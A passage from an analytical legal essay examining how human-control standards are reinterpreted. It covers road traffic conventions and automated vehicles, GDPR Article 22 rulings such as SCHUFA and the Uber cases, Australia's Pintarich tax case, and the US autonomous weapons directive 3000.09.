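The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the ICJ. In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged fifteen, to three strokes of the birch. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court held, by six votes to one, that this was degrading punishment. It called the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument" that judges must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions", and it considered which punishments other European states accepted by then. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, dissented. He thought the Court was using the ban on degrading treatment to reform penal policy, which was not the article's purpose.

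The living-instrument doctrine can reduce a person's protection, although people usually defend it with cases like Tyrer's, where the new reading increases it. *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014) concerned a man whom British troops had detained in Iraq in 2003. The Convention lists the permitted grounds for detention, and wartime internment is not among them. A government can announce that it is suspending certain rights in an emergency, a procedure called derogation, but Britain had not done so. The Court found no violation, partly because member states had consistently not derogated for detentions in wars abroad, which it treated as evidence of how they understood the Convention. Four judges dissented, arguing that derogation existed for exactly this situation.

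American lawyers have argued the general question most fully. William Eskridge, in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1987), held that judges should follow a statute's text closely where it is clear, but give present circumstances more weight where the text is unclear and circumstances have changed in ways legislators did not expect. Legislators cannot foresee everything and rarely return to old statutes. If judges insist on the legislators' original expectations, the law's effects still change, but in ways nobody chose.

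David Strauss's *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001) makes the bolder claim that the US Constitution would have developed in much the same way without most of its later amendments. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it regulate child labour. Too few states ratified it, but in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a federal child labour law anyway. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but Southern states ignored it for most of the next century. Both cases should worry anyone who expects a well-worded clause to secure human control, the second at least as much as the first.

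Originalists, who hold that a constitution's meaning was fixed when people adopted it, object mainly on grounds of consent. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013) that a constitutional provision deserves obedience because a large majority had to agree on it, and that a judge who updates it replaces that agreement with the agreement of a few colleagues. They reply to Strauss that amendments look irrelevant because judges made them so, since few people will spend years campaigning for an amendment when a court may give them the same result.

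Originalists can accept new applications of an old text. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known originalist, wrote the Supreme Court's 2001 opinion that pointing a thermal camera at a house is a "search" under a constitutional provision from 1791. On that approach, a rule that an officer must decide on each strike covers drones that its drafters never imagined, but it cannot come to mean that the officer need not decide.

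Defenders of dynamic reading reply that the amendment procedure has a consent problem of its own, because a small minority can block a change that nearly everyone wants. They add that mistaken readings can be corrected, as when a legislature overrules a court's misreading of a statute by an ordinary vote.

That last reply is a good one for statutes, but it largely fails for a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. If a state adopts a convenient reading of "human judgment" and the other 127 parties want to overrule it with clearer wording, that state can veto the change. Dynamic reading is also easier to defend when a court does it. In *Tyrer*, independent judges interpreted a government's obligation against that government and published their reasons. An armed force that decides what "appropriate" judgment means is interpreting its own obligation, often in private. Eskridge's and Strauss's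 arguments would need much more support to apply there.

### Five working questions

The following list, which no court uses, combines the treaty tests with the objection about consent and adapts both to standards that divide work between people and machines.

1. Does the wording leave room for growth? A generic term in a text with no end date leaves a lot. A definition, a number or a phrase like "at all times" leaves less.
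2. Which steps of the decision inventory moved from a human to a machine? If every step marked *required* is still with a person, the new reading is very probably interpretation.
3. Who adopted the reading? It may have been all the parties, a court, a majority, or only the institution that the standard was supposed to restrain.
4. Did that body publish the reading, and could anyone challenge it?
5. Would the same result, stated openly, have needed an amendment? The way to find out is to write the new reading as a clause, put it beside the old one, and ask whether a legislature or a conference of the parties would have had to vote on it.

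The answers address two separate issues, so they don't add up to a score. The steps that moved and the written-out clause show how big the change is. Who adopted the change, and whether they did so publicly, shows whether the people who agreed to the standard had any say in it. A big change can be legitimate if every party openly accepted it, because treaty law lets the parties as a group settle what their words mean. Adopting a change in secret can deserve criticism even if the change is small and counts as lawful interpretation.

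### Two treaties on driving

Road traffic law is a good test case for the questions because governments faced the same problem under two nearly identical treaties and succeeded in amending only one. The 1949 Geneva convention and the 1968 Vienna convention both require every vehicle to have a driver, and both define a driver as a person. Under the 1949 text, drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals", and the 1968 wording is almost the same.

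In *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2012), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, gave the 1949 convention a permissive reading, under which a vehicle probably meets the requirement if a human is able to intervene in its operation. The United States is a party to the 1949 convention only. Smith's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020) describes a wider range of positions among governments. Some held that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. Others accepted a human with "strategic" control, who picks the destination or can order the car to stop. A third group thought that the conventions were not written with automated driving in mind and so did not apply to it.

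**Room for growth.** "Control" is a generic term, and both conventions run indefinitely, so the presumption from *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* favours a flexible meaning. The mention of animals helps a little too, since a cart horse does some of its own steering. "At all times" and the definition of a driver as a person point the other way. Nor was the baseline ever very firm. According to UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Road Traffic Safety* (2010), the states that oversee the conventions had already asked a small group of experts for amendments that would clarify what "permanent control" by the driver meant. (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts those meetings.)

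The convention requires a driver to be able to control the car, but its text does not require him to turn the wheel himself.

| Step | Ordinary car | A human can intervene | A human has strategic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the destination | Human | Human | Human |
| Watch the road and respond | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Steer, brake and accelerate | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Be able to take over the steering | Human | Human | Nobody |
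| Be able to order a stop | Human | Human | Human |

On Smith's 2012 reading, the machine does nearly all the driving, but the human keeps the ability that the text reserves. On the strategic reading, the human loses that ability, unless ordering a stop counts as controlling a vehicle. Taxi passengers can also name a destination and ask the driver to pull over, but nobody considers them drivers for that reason.

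An intermediate case is the understanding that the UN's road safety working party reached in March 2016, recorded in *自動走行関係の法制度の国際比較* (2017), a Japanese government comparison of national laws on automated driving. The understanding allowed tests with the driver outside the vehicle, as long as the driver was able to control it and was in a position to do so. The driver could leave the car, but no required step was given to a machine. Article 8 does not say where a driver has to sit, so the understanding looks like plain interpretation.

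The authority of a reading depends partly on who adopted it. Smith's 2012 paper was one scholar's opinion, and its authority rested on its arguments. The working party, now called the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, has more authority because it is a body of governments. In 2018 it adopted by consensus a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles, which recommends, for instance, that automated systems obey traffic rules. Governments that favoured the flexible readings saw this as strong evidence that those readings were reasonable. As Smith reports, others accepted the resolution as a first step towards amending the 1968 convention and denied that it endorsed any reading. Article 31(3) requires agreement on what the conventions mean, and the states had agreed only on the resolution's text. UNECE's *Draft common understanding of the Vienna and Geneva conventions* (2017) had, as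 its title indicates, aimed at an agreement on meaning.

On 4 February 2016 the chief counsel of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) answered a letter from Google, which was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards define the driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control, but Google's car had no such seat. NHTSA replied that for this design it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

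The letter is a bolder reinterpretation than anything the working party did, because it replaced a person with software despite a written definition. But it applied only to standards for building cars, and did not change the 1949 convention or the state laws on who may drive. NHTSA also refused to treat software as meeting a brake standard that required a foot control. For provisions like that, Google would need an exemption or a formal change to the rule. In 2022 NHTSA rewrote parts of its crash-protection standards for vehicles without manual controls.

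**Publicity and challenge.** NHTSA published its letter but did not invite public comment beforehand, as it generally must when it changes a rule. The treaty readings were also public, though only people who follow the papers of a working party in Geneva were likely to see them. Both conventions let a party take a dispute over interpretation to the ICJ, but more than a dozen parties to the 1968 text have opted out, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* record. In practice, the check on a government's reading has been the disapproval of other governments.

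Stated openly as a clause, the flexible reading would be something like "a vehicle needs no human driver while software that meets national rules is driving it". Some parties to the 1968 convention proposed nearly that sentence as an amendment, so the parties had to consider it.

### One amendment passed and the other failed

The 1968 convention is easy to amend because a proposal takes effect unless at least a third of the parties reject it, or ask for a conference on it, within twelve months. In September 2014 the UN circulated a proposal from Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy (reprinted in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 2016). The new Article 8(5bis) came into force in March 2016. It treats systems that influence how a vehicle is driven as complying with the control requirement if they meet international technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them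 off, though a human driver was still necessary after the amendment.

Article 34bis went further by providing that the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. Eight governments, including France, Russia and Sweden, submitted the text, which appears in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The article applies only within the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) sets out the accompanying definitions, which describe such a system as one that takes over the continuous work of moving the vehicle, including watching the road and responding to events. The UN's record lists four governments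 that accepted the amendment in writing; the others did not respond. The amendment came into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

The word "deemed" let governments vote for the article without settling whether it changed anything. Smith calls this ambiguity deliberate. States could see the article as an amendment if they thought driverless cars were unlawful under the old text, or as confirmation if they thought them lawful. Britain saw it as confirmation. In its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), the Department for Transport told Parliament that the article was "merely clarificatory" and that both conventions had already been flexible enough.

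The 1949 convention is much harder to amend. Article 31, reproduced in the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to Paragraph 1 of Annex 3* (2015), requires two-thirds of the parties to actively accept an amendment, which today means 69 of 103. Under the 1968 rules, 31 of the 91 parties would have to object to block one.

In October 2015 the sponsors of Article 8(5bis), except Germany, which is not a party to the 1949 Convention on Road Traffic, tried to amend that convention too. The United Nations' *Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22* (2015) gave governments four months to answer. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* record for the 1949 treaty lists a further notice of 22 March 2016 and no acceptance, and Smith wrote in 2020 that no amendment to the convention had ever succeeded. Proposals by Austria in 1962 and France in 1964 had also failed.

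The failure to amend the 1949 text can be interpreted in different ways. A critic of driverless cars can argue that the parties had a chance to relax the control requirement and did not take it. The Department for Transport offers a more mundane explanation, that there was no pressure among the parties to change the text. This is probably nearer the truth, because governments rarely answer circulars from a treaty depositary. Similar silence led to an amendment under the 1968 rules but not under the 1949 rules, so neither outcome is much evidence of what most governments believed.

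The amendment of the 1968 convention is harder to dismiss. If that convention needed Article 34bis to allow cars without a human driver, the 1949 convention, which has nearly the same wording, presumably still needs a similar amendment. Smith noted that a state belonging to both, as 47 did in 2020, might have to argue that the same car has a driver under one treaty and lacks one under the other. Britain avoids this problem by maintaining that neither treaty ever prevented the use of such cars, and Article 34bis was worded neutrally to keep that position available.

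On balance, the reading that a human must be able to intervene is an ordinary interpretation of the 1949 convention. It fits the words and preserves the one ability that the text reserves for a person. The claim that the convention is satisfied when nobody can steer looks more like an unacknowledged amendment, at least when governments first made it. It gave up that ability, only some of the parties adopted it, and others thought the same result required amending the sister treaty. Its best defence is that it was public and anyone could have objected. Smith adds that once automated driving is common, that fact could become a strong argument that it is lawful. Under the Commission's 2018 conclusions, silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in American cities under the unamended text. If the other parties know this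 and still say nothing, their silence may make the claim the agreed interpretation.

### The position in 2026

Governments have meanwhile opened a third route by asking a UN group of experts to draft a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. The group's work has included a line-by-line review of both conventions, according to a 2024 UN agenda. A meeting programme, the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025), lists a session for 9 December 2025. A new treaty would avoid the need to amend the 1949 text, but it would bind only the states that joined it. A state that considers driverless cars unlawful under the 1949 convention would still owe its obligations under that convention to every party that had not joined the new treaty.

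Technical rules are moving faster. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on approving vehicles with automated driving systems, under a separate 1958 agreement on vehicle standards. It will pass unless more than a fifth of that agreement's parties object within six months, so it is still pending in December 2026.

That regulation will also affect the 1968 convention, because Article 34bis accepts whatever technical rules apply at the time, an arrangement lawyers call a dynamic reference. When vehicle engineers revise the regulation, or a parliament revises its own traffic law, they will change what software must do to stand in for a driver without changing the convention's wording. The parties agreed to this openly, by amendment, so it would be unfair to call the later changes concealed. But those changes will affect who or what may drive, and most governments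 will not vote on them.

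## Reading court decisions on automated decision-making

Courts rarely announce that they have changed what humans must decide. They settle a dispute about one loan or one tax bill, and any change lies in how they interpret a particular word. To find it, a reader needs to identify the word the court interpreted, the facts it accepted about what people did, and which practices the rule covers after the decision. The facts matter as much as the word because judges often find a person's involvement sufficient or insufficient without saying which feature of it was decisive.

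Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is a human-control standard in negative form. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, rather than requiring a human to decide. This makes it easy to confuse rulings that strengthen the standard with rulings that weaken it. A court that reads "solely" broadly, so that it covers decisions an employee merely glanced at, strengthens the standard, because a decision then falls outside the rule only if a human played a fuller part in it.

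### From the 1995 directive to the 2018 guidelines

The rule began as Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. In explaining its 1992 draft, the European Commission warned that a human decision-maker might give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective. This warning is useful evidence for the baseline because it shows that the drafters were already worried about people deferring to machines, although their text mentioned only decisions made without people.

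The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Someone must therefore normally take part before the decision is made, but under these exceptions a machine may decide and a person need only review the case if asked.

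A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions can obviously be avoided by having an employee click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines of 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring human involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, quotes a further passage in Dutch, which says that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account.

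If a single human click meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, as a literal reading could suggest, any organisation could escape the rule by having someone click a button. The guidelines also kept the human step and specified some of what it must involve, so by the tests for unacknowledged amendment they look like ordinary interpretation.

### Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam courts had to decide whether human involvement was meaningful when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious activity. A specialised team then investigated, it said, and two team members had to agree before the company deactivated an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*, the district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

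On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. TaxiPoint, a British trade publication, quotes its finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The employees worked at a distant office in Krakow, the drivers had no chance to be heard, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court found a breach of Article 22 for three of the drivers and rejected a fourth driver's claim.

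The two courts interpreted the same word and considered the same review procedure. The appeal court changed the law very little, since the guidelines had already ruled out symbolic involvement, but it required different proof. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees knew and did. After the ruling, a company that relies on human review before the Amsterdam courts needs evidence about its reviewers. It is harder to say which evidence would be enough, because the court relied on several weaknesses together. The judgment does not establish that the court would have upheld Uber's decisions if Uber had heard the driver, or moved the team out of Krakow, alone.

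In two companion cases, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola asked how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and scored them for fraud. The disputed words here were "similarly significantly affects". In 2021 the district court had dismissed a similar claim because it thought the effect on drivers was too small. The appeal court granted most of the requests. It ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. It did not accept that trade secrecy justified withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023 for failing to comply.

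The same rulings also narrowed the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Amsterdam appeal court limited it to decisions that are solely automated under Article 22, so a company that adds a real human reviewer also no longer has to explain its software. Metikoš objects that many people need an explanation even when a human took the final decision, because an algorithm had already carried out the crucial steps. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

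### SCHUFA

Eight months later the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed much the same problem by interpreting a different word. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

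If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 had nothing to say about the score. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The answer was yes, and the reasoning went as follows:

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if that decision is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
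2. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the word is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
3. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, and the question itself described the score as automated. The second condition was therefore met.
4. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
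5. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Its purpose is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing.
6. A narrow reading would make the prohibition easy to circumvent. If the score were only preparation, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores.

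The third step matters most for human control. The Court moved the "decision" back to a point where no human was present, so nothing a bank employee did later could make it a human decision. The Court did not ask whether an employee had seriously considered OQ's application.

| Step | If only the refusal is a "decision" | On the CJEU's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the score | Preparation, outside Article 22 | A decision, unlawful unless an exception applies |
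| Refuse the loan | Inside Article 22 if no human takes a meaningful part | Possibly a second decision |
| Explain the scoring | The agency need not, and the bank usually cannot | The agency must |
| Look again on request | At most the bank's job | The agency's job |

The last row holds even where a national law authorises the scoring. Article 22 requires such a law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and the CJEU held that these include at least a right to human intervention. The article's text expressly gives that right only where the decision is based on a contract or consent.

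There are two good objections to this bold interpretation. First, the preamble's example of an automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which suggests that the drafters had in mind the refusal, not the score. Second, the interpretation depends heavily on a factual finding about banks' habits, which, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, is what makes the score a decision. The same calculation could therefore be a decision when one lender uses it and mere preparation when another does, and the agency may not know which applies.

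Still, the judgment passes most of the tests for fair interpretation. "Decision" is a generic word that the legislature left undefined, an independent court interpreted it in public, and the new reading did not take any step away from a human. That reading also fits the Commission's 1992 concern that people give a computer's result too much weight.

The ruling leaves unclear how "draws strongly" applies when a human reviewer usually agrees with the score. Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, because low scores predict default. Her review is meaningful under the guidelines' approach. But her bank refuses low scorers in almost all cases, which is the kind of evidence that satisfied the CJEU, so the score may still be the decision. Frequent agreement between a person and a machine can mean that the person has stopped thinking or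 that the machine is usually right, and the judgment gives no way to tell which.

### What courts and regulators did next

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU considered what the producer of a credit score must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, though showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

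The case built on SCHUFA but did not settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score for that ruling to apply. National courts and regulators have to decide this lender by lender. A person who wants to use the SCHUFA ruling therefore needs evidence of how the lender's staff use the score, and the lender usually holds that evidence.

Regulators have had an easier time with decisions that involved no human. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers, temporarily for suspected fraud and either temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint, gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore adds little to the meaning of "symbolic" involvement. The European Data Protection Board's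 notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) records that the conduct dated from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has stopped it and has appealed.

A Dutch collective action would broaden the meaning of "decision" further. Stichting WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, claims in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the extract of a summons, that Uber breaches Article 22 each time its system sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses who gets it. A single fare matters little, but economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the courts accept the claim, they will have to decide whether many small automated choices add up to a significant one. They may also have to decide what a human reviewer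 could usefully do about a fare that software sets in seconds.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article's wording as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the opening right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the listed cases. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

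The first change seems to be mostly one of tone, because "allowed only if" and "prohibited unless" can cover the same cases, but it could matter in a doubtful case, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The second change is more substantial. The 2018 guidelines treated an automated decision as necessary only if no effective and less intrusive method was available, and a human decision is often such a method. Under the proposal, a lender could automate a decision even if a human could make it effectively. Many decisions would move from the part of Article 22 that requires human involvement beforehand to the part that provides it on request.

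The proposal addresses only part of the SCHUFA ruling. It would rewrite the "prohibition in principle" that the CJEU found in the article, but leave "decision" undefined, so a credit score could still count as one. Credit agencies would have a stronger justification for automated decisions, but the rule would still apply to them.

The proposal is an open attempt at formal amendment, which needs the agreement of both the member states and the European Parliament. The objections had some effect. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which marks its changes to the Commission's proposal, went to the member states' delegations on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22. *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an update from the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports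 that Parliament was still working on the parts about personal data on 1 April.

In early 2026, the change was a proposal that national governments seemed inclined to drop. Its status in December 2026 is uncertain, so anyone relying on Article 22 should check the current text. Britain, which had the GDPR before it left the EU, replaced its own version of the article by statute in 2025.

### Pintarich

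In all these European cases, the absence of a human helped the person affected. In Australia it did the opposite.

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest and told an officer, Ian Celantano, that he could borrow enough to pay the tax itself. He asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank. Celantano entered some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter, which he did not read before it went out. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest.

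Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded A$344,604.90 more. A year later it cancelled part of that sum. Pintarich argued that the tax office had no power to reconsider, because the letter had already settled the matter.

All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured him. They disagreed about whether anyone had made a decision.

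Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that nobody had made a decision. They relied on a test from an earlier refugee case, which requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that makes it final. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had never reached a conclusion on the interest. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The judges conceded that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought the facts were unusual and unlikely to recur often. They also accepted that the test might not suit every legal question about decisions.

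Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already decide claims in bulk without any human thought. In his view, a court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its own letters by pointing to its officer's private intentions. He doubted such cases would stay rare. He also noted that the bank, too, might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

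Kerr's dissent contains two arguments. The broader one is that a decision may need no human mind. If courts generally adopted it, the output of an official's software could satisfy a law that reserves a decision to that official, which is the kind of reinterpretation a human-control standard is meant to prevent. The narrower argument is that an authorised officer was handling the request and deliberately sent a letter about it. Kerr compared this to dictating a letter and signing the typist's mistaken version unread. Pintarich could have won on this argument alone, without the court accepting that machines can make decisions.

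The majority continued to treat the human mind as essential to a decision, to the taxpayer's disadvantage, even though the agency had chosen the template. *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, in Accountants Daily, reports that the system did not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation. The less control an agency gives its staff over its letters, the easier it may become to argue that no one at the agency decided anything. The majority answered that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This is some protection, but the evidence about an officer's state of mind comes mostly from the agency and the officer.

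The High Court refused permission for a further appeal on 17 October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the majority's view stood. A senior tax officer reportedly said of the outcome, *‘It is a bad look’*, which became the title of a later journal article.

When a court holds that a decision needs a human, readers should also check who can rely on the absence of one. Under Article 22, the applicant can rely on it against the company that automated the decision, whereas in Pintarich the agency relied on it against the applicant. A ruling like Pintarich can formally require more human involvement and still leave people less protected.

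### Which way the courts have moved

In the European cases since 2021, courts have mostly required more of humans. The Amsterdam appeal court wanted proof that reviewers did something, and the CJEU extended Article 22 to a stage of lending that had no human reviewer. But the Amsterdam district court accepted the company's word that two people had checked its decisions, and the appeal court that overruled it also limited the right to an explanation to cases without meaningful human involvement. In the Australian case, the majority required human thought, and the taxpayer lost as a result. The judge most willing to do without it would have ruled for him. These rulings give no basis for predicting whether courts will protect or erode human control.

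The leading cases are also not a fair sample, because they are the ones that were appealed, reported and argued over. The drivers had help from a union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Most people turned down by a system have no such help. The courts were interpreting different laws, too. Article 22 restricts what companies may do with personal data, while the Australian statute gave an official a power to cancel interest, so "decision" served a different purpose in each. A judgment describes a practice as it was when the dispute began, so it is poor evidence of whether Uber's reviewers, or a bank's loan officers, behaved differently afterwards.

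Better evidence would come from collecting every judgment that applied Article 22 in one country over several years, including short dismissals that get little commentary. For each judgment, researchers would record which word the court interpreted, what part the human played in the decision, and how the court ruled. The collection would still omit disputes that companies settle and applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

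## Reading military policy on human judgment

An armed force can reinterpret a human-control standard by rewriting a manual, whereas a court has to publish a ruling. The United States is the best-documented case. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012 without defining "appropriate".

The phrase gets its meaning from documents of different rank. The directive ranks highest because the deputy secretary of defense signs it and it binds the whole department. Joint doctrine ranks next. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues it as general guidance on how the services fight together. The services' manuals and the procedures for particular weapons rank lower still. Officials' statements to diplomats and reporters explain the policy but cannot change it.

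*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest publicly known version of the Department of Defense's directive, requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write doctrine "in accordance with this directive", so doctrine cannot properly loosen it. But the directive also requires training, doctrine and procedures for each weapon, and officers learn from these how much judgment is appropriate. Anyone who compares only successive versions of the directive will miss changes in these materials.

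A directive is also easier to amend than a treaty. The deputy secretary can reissue it by signing it, with no vote outside the department. The Pentagon therefore has less need than a treaty party to pass off an amendment as an interpretation. It matters more whether the department publishes a change and describes it accurately.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the first version on 21 November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement on 25 January 2023.

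| Provision | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core phrase | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same | None |
| Person who may intervene | "a human operator" | "an operator" | None |
| Target selection | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement | Unclear |
| Specific target group | Undefined | A discrete group, such as one tank formation | Tighter |
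| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate clause | Probably small |
| Local defence exempt from senior review | Crewed installations and platforms | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels as well | Looser |
| AI principles | None | Weapons that use AI must follow them | Tighter |

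Some of these changes look more important than they are. In the 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but a machine still can't be the operator, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

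The clause on lost communications is a similar case. The 2012 directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 text drops this clause, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone built to pick its own targets once an enemy jams it would therefore need senior approval, as it would have in 2012.

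The new definition of target selection is harder to assess because it replaces "determining" that a target is to be engaged, which is plainly a decision, with "identifying" one, which could be mere recognition. The change could mean that software that picks out a tank for attack has now selected it, which would put more weapons in the autonomous category and send more to senior review. It could also mean that an operator who confirms that the object is a tank has selected it without deciding to attack, but that reading is difficult to sustain because a semi-autonomous weapon must still leave "the decision to select" with the operator.

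The definition of a "specific target group" excludes a general class, such as a model of tank, but some cases remain unclear. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

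The senior review process changed less than the definitions did. Under both versions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The 2023 text requires a new review if a change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, that waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon.

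The 2023 version loosens the rules mainly through its exemptions. Like the 2012 version, it exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as a salvo of missiles aimed at a ship. The 2012 exemption applied only if the ship or base had people in it. The 2023 version adds weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, so the exemption now covers protecting equipment as well as people. It still doesn't cover weapons that target people.

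Michael Horowitz, who led the revision of DoD Directive 3000.09, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. Many outsiders had believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons, and Horowitz stressed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* adds that the department revised the directive partly because it has to reissue its directives periodically.

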